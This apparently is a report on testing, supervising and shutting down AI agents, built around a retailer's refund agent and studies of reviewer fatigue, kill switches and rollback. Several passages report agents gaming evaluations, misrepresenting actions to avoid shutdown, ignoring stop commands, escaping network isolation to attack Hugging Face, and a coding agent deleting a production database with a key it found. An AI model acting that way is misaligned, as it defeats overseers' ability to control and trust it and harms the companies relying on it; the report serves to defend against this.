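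In a trial by Google and several Singapore agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers logged its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given. Another test, at the property company City Developments, looked for leaks between departments. Testers logged in as users with restricted access, asked indirect questions about other departments, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The retailer could test for leaks between customers by posing as one customer and asking about another's order.

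These tests cover the agent's behaviour, while shutdown drills test whether people can stop it. In section 2.3.3, IMDA recommends continuing to test after launch because the agent's behaviour or its surroundings may change. It also wants companies to define which changes trigger a review, including model updates, tool modifications, new business conditions and worse performance.

A model update can affect how the agent reads every complaint, so earlier results may no longer apply. A new tool can make an old mistake more harmful. If the refund agent gains a tool for changing delivery addresses, a customer who fools it could redirect someone else's parcel.

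The retailer should choose the level of review by what a change could affect, even if the edit is small. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, and a full one for material changes, such as model updates. But the refund agent's instructions contain the refund policy, so changing "30 days" to "60 days" changes which customers get refunds.

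### What the tests cannot show

An agent that makes no mistakes in testing may still make rare errors in use. If an agent gets 1% of claims wrong, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen test claims without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 claims is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But at 1,000 claims a day, an agent with an error rate just below 1% would make almost ten wrong decisions daily.

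A high average score can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

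The scoring shows why consistency is so much harder. A model that answers a question correctly on five of its six tries scores 83% for single-try accuracy. There are 15 ways to choose four of those six tries, and only five of them contain no mistake, so the model scores 33% for being right all four times. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. One test can find a claim that the agent always gets wrong, but it takes repeated tests to find occasional errors.

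The 86% is not a forecast for the refund agent, because Kelly and colleagues used questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the models had no tools. The result is still a good reason to ask a vendor for repeated-run scores as well as average accuracy. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a retailer that accepts photos of damaged goods should test those claims separately. People got about 91% right on the original version of each question.

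The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may adapt their behaviour to score well in evaluations, and may do so even when no evaluation is taking place. The agencies recommend varying the timing and surroundings of tests. The retailer can also make test claims look like live ones and have clerks recheck a random sample of the agent's real decisions. If the agent does much worse on live claims, the test was a poor guide, whatever the cause. The agencies consider current evaluation methods so incomplete that reliable validation of agent security is "nearly impossible". On that view, a good test result justifies giving the agent a little authority, and the company needs evidence from live use before adding more.

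### Widening autonomy in stages

The agencies recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, then expanding or reducing both based on continuous evaluation. According to IMDA, GovTech introduced coding agents this way. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards against attack. It is now extending the agents to other government agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

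To be cautious, the retailer might raise the refund agent's limit to $100 in stages. At first, the agent would only make recommendations, and clerks would decide every claim. The agent could then pay up to $25 without approval, and later up to $100. The retailer should write down the condition for each step in advance. For example, it might raise the limit from $25 to $100 only if clerks recheck 1,000 randomly chosen payments and find no more than five wrong. It should also write down the condition for lowering the limit, because a team that has already promised savings will be tempted to treat any result as good enough.

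Good results with $25 refunds are weak evidence of how the agent will handle $100 refunds, which involve different goods and attract more fraud. The retailer can collect better evidence by having the agent make recommendations on larger claims while clerks still decide them. The clerks should decide before they see the recommendation, or their agreement with it will be little evidence that the agent was right.

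### How well people review an agent's requests

A person's approval is the usual safeguard for actions too risky for an agent to take alone. This safeguard depends on the person noticing when something is wrong, and automation bias makes that less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found this bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, though its strength varies with the task, the display and how accountable people are for the result.

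In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. The volunteers were divided into four groups, each with a different display. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that contains the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

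| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

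Reviewers who saw the ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. More information helped, but it is uncertain whether the consequence statement worked better than the full log. After adjustment, the plausible range for the consequence statement was from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log to 4 points more. The volunteers were unpaid, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. At a real refund desk, unsafe requests would be much rarer and shifts would last longer than 20 minutes, which would probably make reviewers less alert.

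People also seem to be poor judges of their own reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the supplied checks didn't reveal the fault, participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers caught more faults, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For refunds, this suggests choosing reviewers who know the returns business well, even if they have hardly used an agent.

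A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but a company probably shouldn't count on one bad incident to keep its reviewers alert.

High volume makes these problems worse. If the retailer receives 1,000 claims a day, reviewing them all at 33 seconds each, the median for the consequence display, would take a clerk more than nine hours without a break. If only 100 claims exceed $100, reviewing those takes about 55 minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review them, and warns that it can go unnoticed until a failure gets through. Using a simulation that assumes reviewers tire, Turan (2026) shows in *Oversight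 Has a Capacity* how sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending fewer.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult cases that require the most skill. A clerk who has only clicked "approve" for a year may no longer recognise a forged receipt. The retailer can counter this by having clerks decide some claims from scratch.

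### Making approval more than a formality

The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Each request should show what the approver needs to know. For a refund, that includes any earlier refunds on the same order. IMDA suggests keeping requests short and requiring a written reason for decisions on high-risk actions. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

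Reviewers can also do more than approve or refuse an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that let people change a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through a task. It also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A low number of manual approvals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nobody is paying attention.

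IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, to check whether they are still paying attention. A very low override rate or very fast responses may mean that they are approving without reading. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for tracking response time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the fault.

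Override rates are harder to interpret. If the agent is right on 99 of every 100 claims and handles 100 a day, a careful clerk will overrule it only once a day more than a clerk who approves everything. The retailer can get a clearer answer by borrowing the method of these experiments and mixing deliberately wrong claims into the queue. If clerks approve 11 of 20 planted claims in a month, their approval is a weak control, whatever the override rate. Clerks should know that the company does this, and the payment system must never pay a planted claim.

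Software can do some of the checking. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where an agent's data came from and compares each action with the user's restrictions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Such a monitor needs precisely written restrictions. For example, a payment system can automatically refuse a third refund on the same order, which gives the clerk more time to judge whether a customer's story makes sense.

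## What it takes to switch an agent off

Suppose the checks miss something, and overnight the refund agent starts paying claims it should refuse. The on-call engineer has no single switch to turn it off. The vendor's platform runs the agent, another company's model makes its decisions, and the retailer's payment system sends the money. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that each level at which someone could intervene has its own owner, who isn't necessarily the developer or owner of the technology.

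### Five places to intervene

| Layer | What it stops | What it can miss | Who can do it for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the task | The next step of a run | Other runs, and requests already sent | The operator or on-call engineer, in the vendor's console |
| Revoke credentials | New access to systems that check them | Passes issued earlier, and keys nobody knows about | The retailer's identity administrators |
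| Block calls at the gateway | Every tool call that goes through it | Direct connections that go around it | The retailer's security team |
| Disable the model connection | New decisions | Ordinary code that is carrying out earlier decisions | The vendor, which holds the account with the model company |
| Isolate the network | All traffic to and from the agent | Anything already sent | The retailer at its own border, the vendor for its own machines |

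Pausing an agent keeps its work intact for investigators, but a paused agent can resume. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in closed environments called sandboxes, has a more final option, which is to delete the sandbox. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, this cuts off the agent's supervisor program, so the frozen agent can't start again.

Revoking credentials can take several steps. To use the "kill switch" for agents from the identity company Okta, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, the temporary passes that let it into other systems. Tokens it already holds keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too, so an agent that pays refunds may still be able to pay them for a while.

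A gateway is a checkpoint between agents and the systems they use. MuleSoft's *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* describes one that can halt an agent without restarting the platform it runs on. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells this gateway. A gateway has no effect on calls that bypass it, so a direct payment connection that a developer set up for testing and forgot about would still work.

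MuleSoft's gateway can also cut a quarantined agent's connection to the model, according to the company's documentation. It does this by blocking the agent's identity at the proxy that passes requests to the model. The agent then can't make new decisions, but if the model has already produced a list of 40 approved refunds, an ordinary program may still pay all 40 without calling the model again.

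Network isolation is the least selective option and can stop traffic that nobody knew about. It may also cut off other services on the same machine and the connection engineers need to inspect it. The retailer can block the vendor's traffic at its own network border, but it can't isolate the vendor's computers.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

Typing "stop" into an agent's chat is a weak safeguard because it only gives the model another instruction. The model may not receive it until its current tool call has finished. *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* (Hemingway, 2026) therefore recommends keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning. In MuleSoft's product, the management software enforces the stop, so it doesn't depend on the agent obeying. Developers build agents with toolkits called agent frameworks, and *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examines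 the gap between what some of these frameworks' stop commands appear to do and what the frameworks enforce.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems can deceive people, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Even without that risk, a company would need a switch that works independently of the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand the order to stop. An engineer can check a design by asking whether the stop would still work if the model produced random text. Disabling the payment key would still work, but a procedure that relies on the agent to call a "shut down" tool would not.

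The agent must also be unable to reverse the stop, so it can't have permission to renew its own keys, edit the gateway's rules or restart itself. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments where they can't write to logs, which also protects the record of the stop.

The switch needs protection from outsiders. MuleSoft lets operators stop an agent from Slack or Microsoft Teams, which is convenient at night. But an intruder who takes over the right chat account could then close the refund desk, so the system should verify who is giving the order.

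### What survives a careless stop

If Sam Reid, who operates the refund agent, pauses it in the vendor's console at 2:10 a.m. and goes back to bed, several things may still be running.

The agent's sub-agents are one example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervisor agent, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. The refund agent's sub-agents for checking deliveries can only read data and expire after ten minutes, so they can do little harm. A sub-agent that could make payments would be much more dangerous.

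Passing the signal down gets complicated when agents share sub-agents. If the retailer's complaints agent used the same delivery checker, stopping everything below the refund agent would disrupt complaints too. A stop confined to one company's agents has the opposite problem, because it can miss sub-agents that run elsewhere. *VERA* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding which agents should lose their authority when a company withdraws one delegation:

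agents to cut off = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here, G is the map of which person or agent authorised which agent, and e is the link the company is withdrawing. Reach(G) is the set of agents whose authority traces back to an approved starting point. The agents to cut off are those that were reachable before but are no longer reachable without e. The delivery checker keeps its authority because the complaints agent still authorises it. The rule needs a complete map, which a company may not have during an overnight incident. If the map is doubtful and the work can wait, cutting off too many agents is safer than missing one.

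A scheduled job can restart an agent that has been switched off. For example, a job at 3 a.m. might start a new copy to clear the backlog. Platforms may also keep separate records of unfinished work. According to an article on ServiceNow Community, ServiceNow administrators should terminate certain running jobs and separately cancel execution plans stuck "in progress".

Refunds that the agent approved at 2:09 may still be in the payment queue, and the payment system will send them unless someone holds the queue. A developer may also have copied the agent's key into a test script, which can keep issuing refunds while the agent is paused. Disabling the key in the payment system stops both. If the retailer is retiring the agent for good, it should also remove the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity that has only been revoked may keep its registration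 and its trusted links to other systems.

Finally, other agents may be waiting for the refund agent's output. If a stock agent receives no returns data by morning, it may treat this as zero returns and order goods the warehouse doesn't need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, and the stock agent should do so when data is missing.

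### The refund agent's shutdown, step by step

An engineer's instinct may be to pause the agent first. But the pause depends on the vendor's console, while the retailer controls its own payment system and can stop the money even if the vendor is unreachable. The sequence therefore starts there:

1. Disable the agent's key in the payment system and note the time.
2. Hold all the agent's refunds in the payment queue. Don't delete them, because some are valid.
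3. Block the agent's other calls at the gateway, starting with customer email, so that it can't promise refunds that won't arrive.
4. Send new claims to the clerks, and switch off every schedule, trigger and automatic restart that could bring the agent back.
5. Pause the agent and its delivery checkers on the vendor's platform. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and the open claims, then end the runs and revoke the remaining tokens and certificates.
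6. Tell the people who run connected systems, including the stock agent, that the refund data is incomplete.
7. Check the result in the payment system, since the agent's own status page may be wrong. It should show no accepted request from AG-0117 after step 1, and a test request with the old key should fail. Look for similar payments from other accounts as well.
8. Mark every open claim as paid, unpaid or uncertain, and pass the list to the clerks.

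If an intruder may be controlling the agent, the security team should also block the vendor's network traffic right after step 1. With enough staff, the retailer can carry out several steps at once, but nobody should delay step 1 to wait for step 5.

### Safe states and unfinished work

Suddenly cutting off payments leaves some claims half-finished. That is acceptable at a refund desk, because paying a refund a day late is much easier than recovering one paid by mistake. In other settings, the sudden stop may itself do damage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a process plant, which needs to be shut down in sequence. An agent moving records between two databases is more like the plant, because if it stops halfway, some records may exist twice and others not at all.

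The company therefore has to define a safe state for each agent in advance. For the refund agent, this means no money is moving, every claim has a known status and the clerks can take over.

Switching an agent off may involve undoing some of what it did. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context from the changes it has made in the world. Restoring last night's copy of a refund agent's memory resets its context but doesn't recover the money it paid out this morning. The restored agent may also have no record of those payments and make them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, identifies duplicated irreversible actions as a danger of restarts. The payment system can prevent most duplicates by refusing a second payment for the same claim number.

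The company can undo some changes in the world more fully than others. A refund in the queue is reversible, because staff can cancel it before the payment system sends it. Once a refund or an email has gone out, the retailer can only compensate, by asking for the money back or sending a correction. If the agent has shown one customer's address to another, the company cannot make it private again. *Revisable by Design* also classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive, which probably covers chasing hundreds of people for $15 each.

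Database engineers have long used a method called a saga for work that can fail partway. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks a long task into small transactions and gives each one a compensating operation. For a refund, the agent might put the returned item back into stock and then send the money. If the payment fails, the system takes the item out of stock again, which returns the claim to its original state.

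Undoing an agent's actions is harder when several agents are at work. By the time the retailer tries to take the item out of stock, a sales agent may have sold it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with others. It proposes classifying actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

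Ordinary tool descriptions don't help operators much with this. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels don't directly state which action would reverse the effect, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. The retailer should write those four facts into its shutdown procedure for each tool. For example, the entry for queued refunds might say that Reid or the on-call engineer can cancel them in the payment system at no charge until the bank's 6 a.m. batch.

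Undoing an agent's actions seems to get less attention than enabling them. Only 27 of the 435 works coded in *Always-On Agents* exposed any rollback mechanism. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems and found that two clearly described recovery or rollback and 38 partly described it. Neither paper's figures measure how many companies can undo their agents' actions, because systems may have unpublished controls. A buyer should still ask to see a rollback mechanism before assuming that a product has one.

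Before restarting the agent, staff also have to remove whatever caused the failure. Suppose a fraudster's message led the agent to save the note "customers who mention the spring recall get immediate refunds". Deleting the message would leave the note in place, and the agent may have copied the note into summaries or cached plans. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover all of these, along with permissions and workflow rules. It also recommends quarantining suspect material before deleting it, to preserve the evidence.

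### Stopping only part of an agent

A full shutdown is sometimes more than the problem requires. MuleSoft's switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. It also offers a soft stop, which lets current work finish, and a hard stop, which cuts traffic immediately. IMDA suggests matching the response to the severity of the alert. Staff can review minor alerts at a scheduled time, while a more serious alert may pause the agent until a person has reviewed it. A catastrophic failure may call for terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

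The retailer could set the refund agent's payment limit to zero but still let the agent recommend decisions to clerks, as it did when it was new. If the agent misreads only photographs, the retailer could send claims with photographs to clerks and let the agent keep handling the rest.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident. That requires knowing the source of the incident, which the on-call engineer may not know yet. If wrong refunds are going out for an unknown reason, the engineer should stop all payments first and restore the harmless functions later. A soft stop would be a mistake here because the work in progress is causing the damage.

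MuleSoft also promises that one command can return an agent to its exact previous state, so that a false alarm causes a delay of only seconds. That is useful after a false alarm, but after a real one it would restore the faulty agent. In either case, the command doesn't deal with the claims that accumulated in the meantime.

### When a provider hosts the agent

The refund agent runs on the vendor's computers, so the retailer can stop it from reaching the payment system but can't be sure it has stopped running. It could still be processing customers' data or sending email through the vendor's own servers.

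*Law at the Speed of AI* calls for a "legal kill switch", a right to revoke an agent's authority that the parties agree on by contract. A deployer should add terms on stopping to the contract terms that IMDA recommends. The refund agent's shutdown sequence suggests these:

- The retailer can stop the agent itself at any hour, without opening a support ticket.
- If only the vendor can carry out a step, it must do so within a stated number of minutes, and a person must answer the emergency number.
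- A stop covers sub-agents, scheduled jobs, queued work and any copies on backup systems.
- The vendor confirms what it stopped and when, and keeps the logs and memory until the retailer releases them.
- The vendor doesn't restart the agent without the retailer's written approval.
- The retailer pays no penalty for a stop, including one that turns out to be a false alarm.
- The vendor takes part in shutdown drills.
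- If the vendor stops the agent for its own reasons, it gives as much notice as it can and hands over the unfinished claims in a form the clerks can use.

The last term matters because providers also lose access to models. According to Perez, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Any company whose agent depended on either model could have lost access even if the agent was working perfectly. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for such interruptions, which bills in the US Congress could make more common.

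A vendor may offer to switch to another model automatically. Refunds would continue, but an untested model would decide them. Claims should go to the clerks unless the retailer has tested the backup as thoroughly as the original.

### Doing the work by hand

The staff who would have to take over an agent's work may not be able to cope. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical if a lot of money depends on it. *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that off switches don't work in practice without a working human backup, because they cost so much to use that people probably won't use them.

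A retailer that switches off its refund agent may not have enough clerks to replace it. If it gets 1,000 claims a day and a clerk needs six minutes to decide one from scratch, a day's claims take 100 hours of work. Three clerks working eight hours each can decide 240, so the backlog grows by 760 claims a day. After a week, a manager will be under pressure to restart the agent whether or not anyone has found the fault.

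Staff who have only reviewed the agent's decisions may also have forgotten how to do the work. IMDA warns that a company may then be unable to run critical processes manually, and recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving staff enough practice to keep them.

When the agent is off, a fixed-rule program can pay the straightforward claims under $100, and clerks can handle the rest. If the program settles 700 of the 1,000 claims, the other 300 need 30 hours of work, which four clerks can do in a day. The program and the clerks' screens must not depend on the vendor's platform, or stopping the agent would disable them too. The clerks also need working payment accounts, which an administrator may have closed when the agent took over.

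### Permission to be wrong

The registry entry lists five people who may order a stop, including the on-call engineer. People on the list may still fail to act. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any rider had the authority to press it, and doing so required no technical knowledge.

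An engineer who is considering whether to stop an agent has more reasons to hesitate. The evidence is usually unclear, the agent may be earning or saving money, and a false alarm will have that engineer's name on it. Waiting for proof feels responsible, but it can be the more expensive choice. Suppose a stop costs $2,000 in overtime and late refunds, and waiting for certainty would cost another $20,000 if the fault is real. Stopping at once is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault, p, satisfies:

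2,000 < p × (2,000 + 20,000)

Stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm is real is above about 9%. Just over that threshold, an engineer who stopped the agent at every alarm would be wrong about ten times in eleven and still save the company money. If the company punishes false alarms, engineers will wait for much stronger evidence.

The permission therefore has to be given in writing before the incident, by someone senior enough to protect the person who uses it. At the retailer, Helen Marsh, the chief operating officer, could write: "Anyone on the stop list may halt the refund agent if they suspect it is making wrong payments. They do not need proof, and we will not hold a false alarm against them." If there are many false alarms, the retailer should improve the alarm.

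OpenAI has gone further and made stopping the default. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that an AI monitor alerts staff when one of the company's agents appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. That would be far too long for software that sends payments every few seconds.

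Permission to be wrong about a shutdown should have limits. An agent that controls machinery or treats patients can cause harm by stopping, so its stop list should be shorter and its procedure should specify a safe shutdown sequence.

### The dispute over kill switches

Some writers argue that kill switches do not contain AI incidents at all. Smith (2026) writes in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Containment here means limiting in advance what an agent can reach, for example through narrow permissions and isolated networks. Bill Gates has also called a kill switch "not enough" (*Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough*, Slashdot, 2026), but his more immediate worry was people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

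A shutdown control may not prevent harm, because an agent may finish the harmful action before anyone reacts. Perez points out that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere, and that a capable system may work around the stop. The software blog post *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (tianpan.co, 2026) criticizes companies for recording that a switch exists without measuring how fast it works. It calls this "containment theater" when the switch is slower than the damage.

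Vendors have a commercial interest in both answers. MuleSoft sells an agent kill switch, and NVIDIA promotes a hardware design that the company says can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

Much of the criticism applies to a single off button, which few specialists recommend. Feldgoise and colleagues describe switches at many levels, and expect different incidents to need different switches, or several together. Containment can fail too. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a July 2026 internal security test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. There, 700 of them compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

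At the refund desk, the daily limit and the stop cover each other's weaknesses. The limit holds any one day's loss to $50,000, but the agent could lose that much again the next day unless someone stops it. Without the limit, the losses could be enormous by the time anyone orders a stop.

There is also little evidence that companies have tried stopping agents and found it useless. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI systems of all kinds, and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. When an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, the technical means to stop it were usually missing. The critics are right that a company shouldn't give an agent wider permissions just because it has an off switch. When a harmful action takes only seconds, nearly all the protection has to come from limits set beforehand.

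## How long a stop takes and what is lost meanwhile

When an agent causes damage gradually, the loss depends on how soon someone stops it. Stop time, which runs from the first harmful action to the last one the agent starts, has three parts. Detection ends when a person or a monitoring program identifies a problem, decision ends when someone orders a stop, and execution ends when the agent can't start any more harmful actions.

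Suppose the retailer extends the refund agent to a much busier European shop, and at 1:00 a.m. the agent starts paying some claims it should refuse. The on-call engineer gets an alert at 1:45, spends 20 minutes looking for the cause, and orders a stop at 2:05. By 2:10 the payment key no longer works. The stop takes 70 minutes, five of which are spent operating the switch.

A company can easily underestimate its stop time. The engineer's notes begin with the alert, so they show a stop of 25 minutes. Someone has to search the payment records afterwards to learn that the first wrong refund happened at 1:00.

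Wrong refunds can take a long time to detect because customers who receive money they aren't owed rarely complain. Payment totals may not reveal the fault either. If the agent normally pays 18 valid refunds a minute and the fault adds two wrong ones, the volume rises by 11%, which could also happen on an ordinary busy night. That rise would not trigger a spending limit set 25% above the busiest night so far.

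### What the 70 minutes cost

A simple formula estimates the loss:

loss = harmful actions per minute × cost of each × stop time in minutes + cost of actions already queued

The European agent pays 20 refunds a minute. During the fault, 10% of them are wrong, at an average of €80 each, so the retailer loses €160 a minute, or €11,200 over 70 minutes. When the key stops working, another 100 refunds are waiting in the payment queue, and ten of them are wrong. If nobody holds the queue, those ten add €800, for a total of €12,000.

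| Change | Stop time | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 minutes | €12,000 | |
| Halve detection | 47.5 minutes | €8,400 | €3,600 |
| Halve decision | 60 minutes | €10,400 | €1,600 |
| Halve execution | 67.5 minutes | €11,600 | €400 |
| Hold the queue | 70 minutes | €11,200 | €800 |

Halving detection time saves nine times as much as halving execution time. Even a switch that worked instantly would save only €800, the same as holding the queue. A retailer with these figures should spend on monitoring first, because a fast switch does little good until someone notices the fault.

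The formula assumes that the fault does damage at a steady rate. If customers tell each other that the agent is approving everything, the rate will rise. If the rate of wrong refunds doubled every 20 minutes, the 70 minutes would cost about €47,600 before counting the queue. The last five minutes would account for €8,300 of that, so execution would matter much more. The formula also leaves out any money the retailer recovers and the cost of the investigation.

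Execution can also be the slowest part. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database, reports that Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lost hundreds of emails to an agent called OpenClaw. Yue saw what was happening and repeatedly tried to stop the agent remotely, but it ignored her commands and she had to intervene physically. A switch that didn't depend on the agent's cooperation would probably have helped her, whereas better monitoring would not have helped much.

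### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated share trading offers a well-documented precedent. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and ultimately lost more than $460 million. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

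The software split each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so certain orders started the old function on the eighth server. It kept buying and selling after those orders were complete because the counter no longer stopped it.

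| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending unwanted orders. Senior staff see a large position building up in one account. |
| Over the next 45 minutes | The technology team looks for the cause while the system keeps trading. It removes the new code from the seven healthy servers, which wakes Power Peg on those too. |
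| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop. From 212 customer orders, Knight has made 4 million trades in 397 million shares. |

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though it did not build up evenly. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and the final loss depended on the prices at which it could undo those trades.

Knight had two chances to detect the fault. The emails gave it almost an hour and a half of warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, but their monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which source a position had come from.

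Knight's staff therefore seem to have spent much of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do, although the SEC doesn't divide up the time. Knight had no procedures to guide them in a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that the technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A written instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards might have ended the trading within minutes. Knight would have lost about $51 million if it had stopped after five minutes, at the average rate. The engineer at the European refund desk made a similar mistake on a smaller scale by spending 20 minutes looking for the cause while the agent kept paying.

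SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required better controls at brokers with direct access to exchanges. The controls must be designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit, or if it appears to be an error or a duplicate. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

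Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group. Its chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the SEC did not accept this as certifying that the controls themselves complied. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule.

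Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders too.

Knight's fault did not involve AI and was in one way easier to catch than the refund agent's. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed millions of extra orders. With the refund agent, the number of payments looks almost normal, so someone has to check whether the individual decisions are right.

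### When the damage takes seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. When a login failed, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using a key it had searched for and found in an unrelated file.

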